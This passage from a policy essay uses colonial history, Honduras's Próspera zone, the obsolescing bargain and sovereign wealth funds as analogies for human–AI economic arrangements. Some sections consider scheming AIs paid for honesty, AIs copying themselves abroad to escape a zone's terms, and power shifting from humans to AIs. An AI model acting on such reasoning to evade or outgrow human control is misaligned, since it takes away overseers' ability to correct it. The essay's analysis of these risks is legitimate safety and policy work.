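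*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this coercion. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, the Native group chooses how strongly to resist, and the settlers then make an offer. If the group refuses, the two sides go to war. The settlers use early violence to get a lower price, and use more of it when resistance is difficult. Open war is less likely when the Native group depends on the settlers' economy. Outside activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price.

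This result complicates the argument that trade between humans and AIs would keep the peace. Dependence can prevent a war and still leave the dependent side with worse terms every year. Anyone judging such an arrangement would need to track who owns the land, chips and power stations, as well as the number of attacks.

The North American pattern had at least one long exception. The Acadians, French colonists around the Bay of Fundy, lived in unusual peace with the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until Britain began deporting the Acadians in 1755. The Acadians farmed mainly on tidal marshes they had drained, so they took little of the land the Mi'kmaq used. AIs and humans might likewise get along more easily if they needed different things, but both need electricity and places to generate it.

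### Groups that met only in the market

J. S. Furnivall, a British official in Burma who became a critic of colonial rule, described Burma and Java as "plural societies" in *Colonial Policy and Practice* (1948). Europeans, Chinese, Indians and the local population lived under one government, but each group kept its own religion, language and customs. Furnivall wrote that "they mix but do not combine". They met as individuals in the market and had little in common except trade.

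Furnivall thought this made markets harsher. In most societies, custom limits what people will do to one another for money, and voters can support a law against a practice that most of them find cruel. A plural society had no shared customs to set such limits, so the cheapest producer won, whatever the harm to society. He believed that only the colonial power's force held such a society together.

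Lower Burma shows how damaging a legal market could be. Moneylenders from southern India, the Chettiars, lent to Burmese rice farmers with land as security. When rice prices collapsed in the 1930s, farmers could not repay, and the lenders' share of the farmland in the main rice districts rose from about 6% to about 25%. Most of the lenders would have preferred repayment to land. Anti-Indian riots broke out in 1930 and 1938, though disputes over jobs and religion also contributed.

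Colonial Burma is a difficult case for Barnett's argument that strangers can live in peace under shared property law. Burma had courts, contracts and secure titles, and these sped up the transfer of land. Furnivall probably overstated how separate the groups were, since many people married outside their own group, and colonial governments had created some of the divisions themselves. But colonial Burma also supports the objection that courts keep order only while the state is stronger than everyone who appears before them.

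### Which part would AIs play?

Harari compares AIs to the company. That comparison fits if AI-run firms come to supply revenue or services that a government cannot do without. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, instead compares the English East India Company with today's technology giants. According to the essay, the giants have no armies and less economic power, but their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. On present evidence, the technology giants are the closer match, because they own the models and the data centres.

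AIs could also resemble the settlers, a group that grows quickly and wants more land and energy each year. Humans would then be in the position of the Native peoples, and Tegmark's human-only zones would be the reserved land. In North America, the government kept moving the boundaries of reserved land because the settlers grew stronger and it had less to lose by breaking its promises. The number of AIs could grow much faster than the number of settlers arriving by sea.

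In most current proposals, however, AIs would begin as the confined group, under rules that humans write and can change. An AI that had its own goals and knew the history of these treaties would have good reason to doubt a promise that its domain would be permanent.

The same AIs might start as the confined group and later become strong enough to act as settlers. Japan is the closest parallel among these cases, since it accepted foreign courts when it was weak and negotiated their removal once it was strong. But the foreign powers still had their own countries after giving up those courts, whereas humans who had to give way to AIs would have nowhere else to go.

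Other differences make the colonial record a poor guide to how fast things would happen. Disease greatly weakened Native nations in North America, and ordinary contact with AIs would not weaken humans in that way. A modern regulator can freeze a bank account within hours, whereas Parliament waited months for news from Calcutta. Humans also choose how to train AIs, while Native nations had no say in what settlers wanted. However, Brakel (2026) points out in *Should AIs be people too?* that the Dutch company could act only as fast as its human officers, a limit that AI systems do not share.

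The moral difference between these cases and AI matters even more. The people of Banda and the Cherokee were the moral equals of those who killed or displaced them. What happened to them was wrong, and would have been even if it had produced a lasting peace. People disagree about whether anyone can wrong an AI. Brakel rejects comparisons between AI rights and women's suffrage and cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum felt that denying AIs personhood resembled the reasoning of American slave owners, but he finally rejected the comparison.

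If AIs have no moral standing, the colonial cases are useful only as evidence about power and broken promises. If some AIs do have moral standing, confining them to a territory could be a serious wrong even if it prevented a war. And if AIs were in the position of the settlers, the people losing their land would be humans, whose moral standing nobody disputes.

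## What do special economic zones and charter cities show?

Since the late 1950s, many governments have chosen to create areas with separate rules, which colonial powers had imposed by force. In a special economic zone, a state lifts some of its own taxes, customs duties or regulations to attract business, as Japan did with traffic rules in its robot zone. The state still writes the zone's rules and can change them. In a charter city, a new authority writes and enforces the rules, and the state gives up much of its power to intervene.

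The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. He argued that bad rules survive in poor countries partly because changing them for everyone means overcoming the people who benefit from them. A new city on empty land would need agreement only from people who chose to move there. Investors would still doubt a weak government's promise to leave the city alone, so Romer wanted a country with trusted institutions to act as guarantor and enforce the city's charter. One of his examples was a Canadian-run city at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. His model was Hong Kong, though Britain had acquired it by war and for most of its rule gave residents no vote on who governed them.

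No country has built a city with a foreign state as guarantor, but ordinary special economic zones are common. In its *World Investment Report 2019*, the UN trade body UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 of them in 147 economies, up from about 4,000 five years earlier. Almost half were in China.

### Shenzhen

China opened its first four special economic zones in 1980. The largest was in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, in a county of about 300,000 people that grew into a city of 17.6 million by 2020. Foreign firms in the zone paid lower taxes and could hire and fire more freely than firms elsewhere in China. Shenzhen also tried out rules that the rest of the country did not yet have. In 1987 it auctioned the right to use a plot of land, and China amended its constitution the next year to permit such sales.

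A fence about 85 km long separated the Shenzhen special economic zone from the rest of China, and Chinese citizens needed a permit to pass through it. The fence lost its purpose as other regions adopted similar rules, and the government formally abolished the boundary in 2018. Beijing appointed the city's leaders throughout, so it could have ended the experiment at any time. Shenzhen is therefore good evidence for trying out new rules in one place, but it offers little evidence about what happens when a state gives up control of territory.

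The zone's rules may not have caused Shenzhen's growth, because a port beside Hong Kong would probably have boomed once China opened to trade. Jin Wang's *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) dealt with this problem by comparing Chinese municipalities that received zones early with those that received them later. The government eventually thought both groups suitable for zones, which makes the comparison fairer than one between Shenzhen and a remote farming district. Wang found that a zone raised foreign investment per person by about 22% without crowding out domestic investment. Wages rose by about 8% and living costs by about 5%, so workers could buy more. Later zones brought smaller benefits, and more of their activity came from firms relocating.

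### Why most zones do not outgrow their countries

The World Bank looked beyond China in *Special Economic Zones: An Operational Review of Their Impacts* (2017). Few zones publish reliable output figures, so the review used satellite measurements of light at night instead. It compared the growth of light around 346 zones in 22 countries from 2007 to 2012 with growth in each country as a whole. Most zones did not grow faster than their countries. Light is a rough measure, since an empty office can be as bright as a full one, and the period included a global recession. But UNCTAD used other methods and reached a similar conclusion, that zones tend to grow quickly while companies are moving in and then at about the national rate.

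One reason is that a zone still depends on the country around it. It needs working roads and reliable power, which a tax exemption does not provide. Governments have often put zones in poor regions for political reasons, far from suppliers and skilled workers. Tax breaks are also easy to copy, so a neighbouring country can offer the same ones a year later. Some of a zone's growth also comes from businesses that relocate from elsewhere in the country. If a factory with 500 workers moves 30 km into the zone, the zone gains 500 jobs, but the country gains none and the treasury loses the tax.

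A zone's slow growth relative to the rest of the country can also be a sign of success. Once China had extended Shenzhen's rules to other parts of the country, the zone had less of an advantage to offer.

Relocation would be a bigger problem for an AI zone because software is much easier to move than a factory. As in Hoel and Aguirre's Marshall Islands scenario, AI-run companies could register in the zone and keep serving the same customers elsewhere, so the host state would gain little beyond fees. An AI zone is more likely to create new activity if it offers benefits that an exemption cannot, such as cheap electricity or a court that settles agents' disputes quickly.

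### How Honduras created its zones

Honduras came closest to building a charter city. In 2011 its Congress amended the constitution to allow self-governing regions based on Romer's idea. Romer was supposed to chair a commission to oversee them, but he withdrew in September 2012 after the government signed an agreement with private investors without telling him.

Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article strongly opposed to the zones, reports that critics brought more than 50 constitutional challenges. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the judges who had ruled against the scheme, and in January 2013 it passed a new constitutional amendment for the zones, now called Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. A detailed law followed in September. The Supreme Court, with new members, upheld the zones in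 2014.

The most neutral account of what came next is in the *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) from the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body where investors can bring claims against states. According to the decision, the new constitutional text gave the zones administrative autonomy but kept them under national law on sovereignty, justice, defence, foreign relations, elections and passports. A committee for "best practices" and a technical secretary governed them. No foreign state acted as guarantor. Instead, the law promised that if Congress repealed it, it would still apply to investors with a legal stability agreement until the agreed term ended, and that term had to be at least ten years.

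In December 2017 a Delaware company, now called Honduras Próspera, applied to set up a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán, where it had secured rights to buy 188 acres. The committee certified the zone the same day. Próspera's charter offered tax incentives and a bill of rights, sent disputes to a private arbitration centre by default, and provided for the zone's own police, intelligence service, prosecutors and prisons. These powers seem hard to reconcile with a constitution that kept justice under national law.

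Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) says the company's investors planned to earn money by charging residents for governance and by developing and selling land. It also says they raised more than $166 million, brought in healthcare companies and created thousands of jobs.

### Repeal, a claim for billions and a court ruling

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022 Congress passed two decrees. One repealed the ZEDE law immediately. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it needed a second vote in the next legislative session. Deloitte's *Legal Alert* (2024) notes that the session closed in October 2023 without that vote. For more than two years after the repeal, the constitution still allowed the zones, but no ordinary law provided for them.

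Próspera and two related companies filed a claim at ICSID in December 2022. Press reports put it at nearly $10.8 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual GDP. Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) gives $10.7 billion. The claim is now much smaller. In their October 2025 memorial, the companies ask the tribunal to restore their rights or, failing that, to award them $1.63 billion for their investments and $1 million for moral damages. The $1.63 billion is almost ten times what they say they raised. They cite $10.6 billion as their experts' average estimate of what the business plan would have been worth if Honduras had let them carry it out.

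On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the ZEDE framework unconstitutional and void from the beginning. According to Sarmiento (2026), in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*, the judges held that it violated unamendable articles of the constitution on the organisation of the territory, the justice system and economic planning. Castro welcomed the decision, and Centroamerica360 quotes her as saying that justice meant not selling the country's territory in parts or privatising its sovereignty.

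The investors object most strongly to the ruling's retroactive effect. Próspera ZEDE points out that five justices dissented and that a Honduran statute protects legal situations already settled when a law is struck down. Its technical secretary told Radio América that the ruling was political and that more than 235 companies had formed under the zone regime. In their memorial, the investors accuse Castro's government of stacking the court.

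Honduras can argue that no Congress may give away what the constitution reserves to the nation, and that Congress got its second attempt past the court only after dismissing the judges who had blocked the first. The investors can argue that a state shouldn't recruit investors under a law, defend the law in court and then treat everything done under it as void. But they could have seen from the 2012 ruling and the judges' dismissal that the zones might not outlast the party that created them.

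The parties also dispute how long the promised protection should last. The companies claim 50 years under an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait, relying on a clause that entitles investors in the zones to the best treatment Honduras gives under any trade agreement. According to ICSID's summary, Próspera's own stability agreement ends in January 2064 or ten years after repeal, whichever comes first. Counting from April 2022, it would end in 2032. Honduras denies that the agreement binds it.

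### After the change of government

Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the Próspera case continued because the companies had already filed it. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the companies should have gone to Honduran courts first. Honduras then asked for a separate ruling on six further objections, including that the claims touched its essential security and that Próspera was never properly established. The tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) because the main objections overlapped with the substance of the dispute. It has not yet decided whether Honduras broke its obligations or owes anything.

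Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, became president in January 2026. His government rejoined ICSID, effective 16 August, which Mason (2026) describes in *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* as a message to foreign investors. But the zones were still legally void in late September, as Cruz (2026) reports in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*.

Próspera kept operating anyway. In September 2026 it appointed its own civil prosecutor. Dagoberto Aspra, the state's attorney general for civil matters, at first considered talks but then decided that the appointment had no basis in Honduran law (Lopez, 2026, in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). His office filed a criminal complaint accusing Próspera executives of treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, 2026, in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra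 ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). The next day Próspera proposed talks with the state (El Heraldo, 2026, in *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*).

Four years after the repeal, the zone had no valid basis in domestic law, but no government had closed it. This is probably partly because a forced closure would strengthen the investors' pending claim. Honduras may have to pay more than the investment it attracted, and the investors have property whose legal status could change after any election.

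### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a general version of this problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company digs a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the host state offers generous terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the state demands more.

Suppose a company is considering a data centre that would cost $1 billion and earn $200 million a year before tax. Suppose also that the centre never wears out and that the company could earn 10% a year on its money in another country. The company will build only if it keeps at least $100 million a year after tax, so the state can take at most $100 million in tax. Once the centre is built, the company could recover only $300 million by selling the equipment, and that money would earn $30 million a year elsewhere. The company will now stay if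 it keeps anything above $30 million a year, so the state can raise the tax to almost $170 million.

A company that expects this won't build unless something restrains the state. Some companies have protected themselves from expropriation by giving other parties a financial stake in their business. In the 1960s Kennecott, an American copper company in Chile, had the Chilean state guarantee the loans for an expansion and sold future copper to customers and banks in several countries. When Chile nationalised the company's mines in 1971, it couldn't break those contracts without antagonising the customers and banks. Investment treaties serve the same purpose by making a state liable for compensation if it breaks its promises.

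Honduras fits Vernon's theory only in part. It courted investors, gave them long guarantees and repealed the zone law after they had built. But in Vernon's theory, the host state wants to keep the business and take more of its profits. Castro's government objected to the zone's existence, so a larger share of the profits would not have satisfied it.

The bargain also does not always shift in the state's favour over time, which matters for AI. Stephen Kobrin's research on manufacturing in the 1980s found little sign of this shift in industries where technology changes quickly and factories depend on a company's worldwide network. A host state that seized such a factory would soon own an outdated one.

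### Which way would a bargain with AIs decay?

An AI zone would have some assets that cannot move, chiefly buildings, cooling systems and connections to the power grid. If AIs with their own goals owned these, they would be in the same position as the company after construction. The host state could raise the price of electricity each year, and the AIs would have to pay or abandon what they had built.

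If the AIs only rent computing in the zone, the state would have leverage over its own investors but hardly any over the AIs. Suppose the AIs pay $250 million a year and could rent equivalent computing abroad for $260 million, including the cost of moving. If their bill rose by more than $10 million, they would copy themselves to the other country and leave. So if the state raises its tax by $70 million, at least $60 million of it falls on the human company that owns the building.

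| Change after the zone opens | Whose position improves | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Builders finish the data centres and power lines | The host state's | The chips soon need replacing, and investors can refuse to pay for new ones |
| The AIs acquire property in the zone | The host state's | The AIs keep most of their money abroad |
| The AIs can run just as well in other countries | The AIs' | Other countries refuse to host them, or computing is scarce |
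| Hospitals, banks and tax offices come to depend on the AIs | The AIs' | The state keeps staff and older systems that can take over |

AIs that left the zone would still need computing power to run, so a group of countries could restore much of the state's leverage by agreeing not to host them. Such an agreement would be hard to maintain because each country could gain by breaking it. Tax breaks spread from one zone to another for the same reason.

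The bargain would most likely shift first in favour of the host state and later in favour of the AIs. In the first years the AIs' work would be replaceable, the buildings would be new, and humans could switch everything off with little loss. Ten years later, closing the zone might mean closing the country's hospitals for a month. The East India Company's hold on British revenue grew in the same way. An AI zone differs from a mine because the AIs could become more valuable to the host as their capabilities improve. If those capabilities stopped improving, the shift in favour of the AIs might never happen.

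This makes long guarantees risky. Fifty years of legal stability would protect the AIs while they were weak and most needed protection, but it would also bind the state for decades after the AIs had become the stronger party. A ten-year guarantee limits that danger but gives the AIs reason to worry about what happens when it expires. As a compromise, the state could be allowed to close the zone at any time if it paid compensation from money already deposited in another country. Having to pay would discourage the state from closing the zone to seize the AIs' earnings, but it could still do so to stop an accident.

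Investment arbitration would not give AIs such protection today. ICSID hears claims from people and companies of member states, and an AI is neither. A company run by AIs might qualify, but its owners would collect the award.

### Who agreed to the zone?

Romer argued that charter cities would have their residents' consent because everyone would have chosen to move there. Honduras did not meet this standard. The constitution required a referendum before a zone could open in a populated area, but exempted areas of low population density, and nobody on Roatán voted on Próspera. Some villagers in Crawfish Rock, beside the zone, said the developers had not made clear that they were planning a zone with its own laws. They also feared losing their land, because the ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate property for zones. Próspera said it would not take expropriated land.

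In their memorial, the companies reply that 40% of Crawfish Rock depends on Próspera and that they brought the community running water and English classes. They also cite a 2022 poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named opposition to the zones as a main reason for their vote. Neither figure shows consent, because people can depend on an employer whose powers they would have voted against, and a voter can dislike the zones but care more about jobs or crime. The poll does weaken the claim that Castro won because of opposition to the zones.

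Even residents who chose Próspera had limited power there. In *Prospectus on Próspera* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a nine-member council, with five elected members and four appointed by the company. Important decisions need six votes, so the elected members can't pass one without the support of at least one company appointee. Defenders can answer that dissatisfied residents may leave, which is reasonable for an investor with homes in two countries but not for a family whose village was there before Próspera.

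It would be hard to tell whether AI agents consented to a zone's charter. Migrants to Shenzhen could compare the city with the place they had left, but many AI agents would start running inside the zone and have nothing to compare it with. Their developer could also train them to approve of the charter, in which case a unanimous yes vote from a million agents would show only that the training had worked. A better test would be to let systems from several developers that wouldn't profit from the zone choose between real alternatives. The most convincing evidence of consent would be that agents stayed when they had the right to leave, but that is the right that humans worried about safety would be least willing to grant.

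Whether a zone needs the agents' consent depends on its aim. A zone built to contain accidents among agents that work for human owners does not need it, just as a robot zone does not need the robots' consent. It does need the consent of the neighbours, who would share its power supply and suffer if something escaped. A zone meant to keep peace with AIs that have their own goals also needs the AIs' acceptance, whether or not they have moral standing, because they will try to change or escape terms that they were only trained to say they like. The host country's voters would have to accept those terms too. In Honduras, one party wrote a guarantee for the zones into the constitution, but it gave little protection once the next party won an election promising to remove it.

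## What do sovereign wealth funds show about keeping two economies apart?

Honduras tried to separate its zones by territory and law. Other countries let a very profitable industry operate at home but keep most of its earnings out of the local economy by using a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund.

Sovereign wealth funds usually get their money from oil. An oil industry, like an AI domain, can earn vast sums with few workers. Oil and gas have recently supplied around a fifth of Norway's national output, while extraction employs only a few per cent of its workers. A cluster of data centres could likewise earn billions with a few hundred technicians. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that AI is separating the creation of wealth from jobs, so most of the wealth will go to whoever owns the machines. But AI agents, unlike oil,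 compete for work with people such as accountants, and no fund can prevent that competition.

### Dutch disease

*The Economist* coined the term "Dutch disease" in 1977, after large gas exports had coincided with a decline in Dutch manufacturing. Suppose a factory sells tables abroad for $100 each and spends 900 kroner locally to make each one. At 10 kroner to the dollar, it makes a profit of 100 kroner a table. Then the country starts exporting oil. The oil companies and the state exchange their dollars for kroner, and the dollar falls to 8 kroner. The factory now receives 800 kroner for the same table and loses 100.

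The state also spends its new money on roads and hospitals. Builders and nurses earn more, so the factory has to raise wages to keep its staff. Its costs rise to 950 kroner a table, and it closes. When the oil runs out, the exchange rate may return to its old level, but by then the factory's workers and suppliers have moved on.

An AI zone with foreign customers could set off the same sequence. It would also compete with local firms for electricity, land and electricians. In 1982 the economists Max Corden and Peter Neary distinguished the damage from spending the new income from the damage that occurs when a booming industry draws workers and capital away from other industries. A fund can reduce the first kind but does little about the second.

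### How Norway slows the money down

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns shares in many of the fields. The state's net income from oil goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad, so most of the money does not push up the krone or Norwegian wages when it arrives. A fiscal rule limits how much comes back by requiring yearly spending from the fund to average its expected return after inflation (EnergyMarketPrice, 2025). The government first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

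The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is nearly 4 million kroner for each resident, and 3% of it is about 660 billion kroner. The government proposes to spend 608.4 billion in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The rule applies to the average over time, so a government can spend less in good years and more in a recession. The 3% estimate has been cautious so far. The fund's real return after costs averaged 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*.

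A small country could treat income from an AI zone the same way. Suppose the zone pays the state $20 billion a year for 20 years and then closes, and the state's fund earns 3% a year after inflation.

| | Yearly spending if the state spends everything | Yearly spending if the state saves everything and spends 3% of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $20 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Year 10 | $20 billion | $6 billion |
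| Year 20 | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| After the zone closes | Nothing | $12 billion |

A sovereign wealth fund gives local firms time to adjust and leaves the country with an income afterwards. Limits on exchanging an agent currency also slow the flow of money between two economies, but they don't build savings.

Norway's oil economy still has a large effect on the rest of the country. According to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the original budget for 2026 planned for the fund to pay for 26.8% of state spending. The fund keeps about 70% of its money in shares, so a stock market crash would put that spending under pressure. If the fund lost a quarter of its value, the 608.4 billion kroner planned for 2027 would be 3.7% of what was left. But Norwegian industry has survived, and Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, found that manufacturing and non-oil services were gaining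 ground in exports before the recent conflict in the Middle East.

Norway's parliament could abandon the rule by a simple majority but has kept it for 25 years, probably because the country already had competitive elections, a working tax system and a professional civil service when it found oil in 1969.

### Alaska and Nauru

Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into its Permanent Fund and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend gave voters a reason to watch the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of its earnings on government.

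The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. When oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Legislators now argue every year over how to divide the fund's earnings between dividends and public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, saved part of the income from its phosphate mines in a trust that held more than A$1 billion at its peak. Much of the money went abroad, as Norway's does, but nothing effectively limited what the government could do with it. The government bought hotels and a Melbourne office tower, ran an airline at a loss and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed. It borrowed against the trust's assets and could not repay when the phosphate ran low, and in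 2004 its creditors took control of its Australian properties. Nauru started a new trust in 2015 and gave foreign donors seats on the committee that runs it.

### Chad's law and the World Bank

Chad accepted much stricter outside control. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to support a 1,070 km pipeline from oil fields in southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil paid for most of it, but they wanted the Bank involved because they considered the project politically risky. The Bank insisted that Chad first pass a law reserving the oil revenue for particular uses.

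Under the 1999 law, oil royalties and dividends went into an account in London. Of every $100, $10 was for future generations, $72 for health, education and other priorities, and $4.50 for the region that produced the oil. The government could spend the remaining $13.50 freely. A committee that included members from outside the government had to approve spending.

Oil began to flow in 2003. By December 2005, Chad's government was facing a rebellion and short of cash. That month, parliament abolished the fund for future generations, added security to the spending priorities and roughly doubled the share the government could spend freely. The World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen. Chad then threatened to shut off the oil, and in July 2006 the two sides agreed that Chad would devote 70% of its budget to reducing poverty, but Chad kept buying weapons. In September 2008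 Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed for the project, and the Bank withdrew.

By then Chad was earning more than $1 billion a year from oil, so repaying the Bank cost it less than a month's revenue. This was a clear case of the obsolescing bargain, because Chad had needed the Bank to get the pipeline built but did not need it to keep the oil flowing. The London account gave the Bank some power for a few months. It might have worked for longer if the companies had also been willing to stop pumping, but they wanted to recover the billions of dollars they had invested.

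Norway can also rewrite its own rule. But a Norwegian government that raided the fund would face voters who think of the money as theirs, while the Chadians who lost most from the new law had little power over President Idriss Déby. A spending rule is therefore safest when the people it benefits can punish whoever breaks it. If AIs agreed to pay a third of their profits into a human fund, the promise would be fairly secure while humans controlled the supply of chips. Once the AIs could make their own chips, they could break the promise more safely, as Chad's government could after the pipeline opened.

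### Funds that citizens would own

Current proposals would give the fund to citizens. The most ambitious is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would take half the stock of companies that do AI work and have at least $200 million in annual receipts. If a company also has other businesses, the bill would cover only the AI part. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion, according to Newsday (2026). His office names Norway and Alaska as precedents.

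Sanders's fund would resemble Norway's only in part. Norway invests its oil money in small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so its savings depend less on oil each year. Sanders's fund would start with only AI stock, so its value would fall whenever the AI industry did badly. It would also pay out more than Norway's. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If the stock returned only 3% a year after inflation, that payout would halve the fund's real value within about 35 years. AI stock might return far more, but the public would be relying on it to do so.

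The managers of the two funds also have different duties. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) gives the fund's objective as the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. Sanders's seven commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability as well as solvency. They could do so through the votes and board seats the government would gain in the companies. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) cites a warning from the Congressional Research Service that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer in court. Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect AI companies to move abroad.

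OpenAI proposed a milder version in April 2026. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* describes a public fund, seeded by AI firms, that would invest in long-term assets and pay the returns to Americans as dividends. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objects that the mechanisms are vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the plan was a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Altman has since suggested that OpenAI and its leading competitors each give 5% of their stock. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the incentives perverse. The worry is reasonable, since a government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it orders the company to delay a dangerous model.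 A 50% stake would make that loss ten times larger, although it would also give the government the votes to impose the delay as a shareholder.

### Assets in trust for AIs

These funds would share AI profits among humans but give an AI with its own goals nothing to lose. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly pursue such goals but would probably fail if they rebelled. Humans could offer to pay these AIs for revealing their goals or for working honestly. Some payment might come years later, so the AIs would need to trust humans to honour the deal.

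A trust could make that easier to believe. An AI cannot sue for its money, but Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) suggests that humans sign contracts with one another about how they will treat AIs, so that a human can sue if a developer breaks its word. Similarly, US states already let people leave money in trust for a pet's care, with a person appointed to enforce the trust. Many states also allow trusts for other purposes that have no human beneficiary, though often for no more than 21 years.

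For example, a developer might place $100 million with an independent trustee in another country, to buy computing time for an AI's chosen project if the AI discloses a hidden flaw in its training. The developer could not take the money back, but a government could freeze it, as the World Bank did with Chad's account. Humans would benefit from this too, because they could threaten to withhold the money without attacking anything. The trustee might also struggle to determine whom to pay, because by the time the payment fell due, the developer might have retrained or deleted the AI, or a thousand copies might each claim the full amount.

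A large trust could also upset the balance of power. If AIs owned 1% of the world's wealth and reinvested everything at 20% a year, while the rest grew at 2%, they would own half of the world's wealth in about 28 years. Norway limits withdrawals from its fund so that the fund will last. Humans might want the opposite rule for AIs, a minimum yearly payout that stops the trust from growing much faster than the economy around it. The rule would also have to limit what the AIs could buy, because they could spend the payouts on computing that makes them more powerful.

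An AI-owned fund that bought human companies would raise the same suspicion that foreign state funds raised in the 2000s, when governments feared that China or the Gulf states might use investments for political ends. In 2008, a group of countries with such funds agreed on the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary standards. Under these, a fund should publish its purpose and who governs it, obey the host country's rules, disclose any aims besides financial return, and avoid using privileged information from its government. These conditions would be sensible for an AI-owned fund too, but nobody penalises a fund that ignores them, so a host state would also need binding limits. Norway's fund, for example, generally may not hold more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares. A host could set a lower limit for power and chip companies, and would have to add together the holdings of related AIs'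 funds.

### A government that needs its citizens less

Even a well-run fund could change politics by giving the government an income that does not depend on its people. Suppose a state spends $100 billion a year and raises $80 billion of that by taxing people's work. If a tenth of workers strike or emigrate, it loses $8 billion. If AI revenue later replaces three quarters of those taxes, losing the same share of workers costs it only $2 billion. The state can then ignore strikers more easily, and it has less reason to pay for workers' schools and hospitals.

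Political scientists call a country that depends mainly on resource income a rentier state. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He also found evidence that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between oil and weaker democracy in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that a country did not generally become less democratic as its resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to the state, to private owners or directly to citizens.

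*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the concern beyond taxes. States, markets and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human workers, soldiers, customers and voters. As AIs take over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI rebels. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explicitly compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They fear that companies and governments will stop investing in people once AI produces more than people do.

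Some replies point to democracy. Norway has had oil income for half a century and remains free, and citizens with capable AI advisers might notice they were losing influence and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, because a state or company that kept humans in charge even when that was less efficient would fall behind those that did not. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and build tools that make people more productive, so that governments still need them. That would help as long as a person with an AI does better work than the AI alone.

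The other common answer is ownership, the idea behind Sanders's fund. People who own shares in AI companies can live without wages. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that passive owners tend to lose power to whoever runs the economy, as Europe's landed aristocracy did to industrialists. Alaska's dividend shrank even though voters liked it and could remove the politicians who cut it. A government with AI police and AI tax collectors would have less to fear from angry shareholders.

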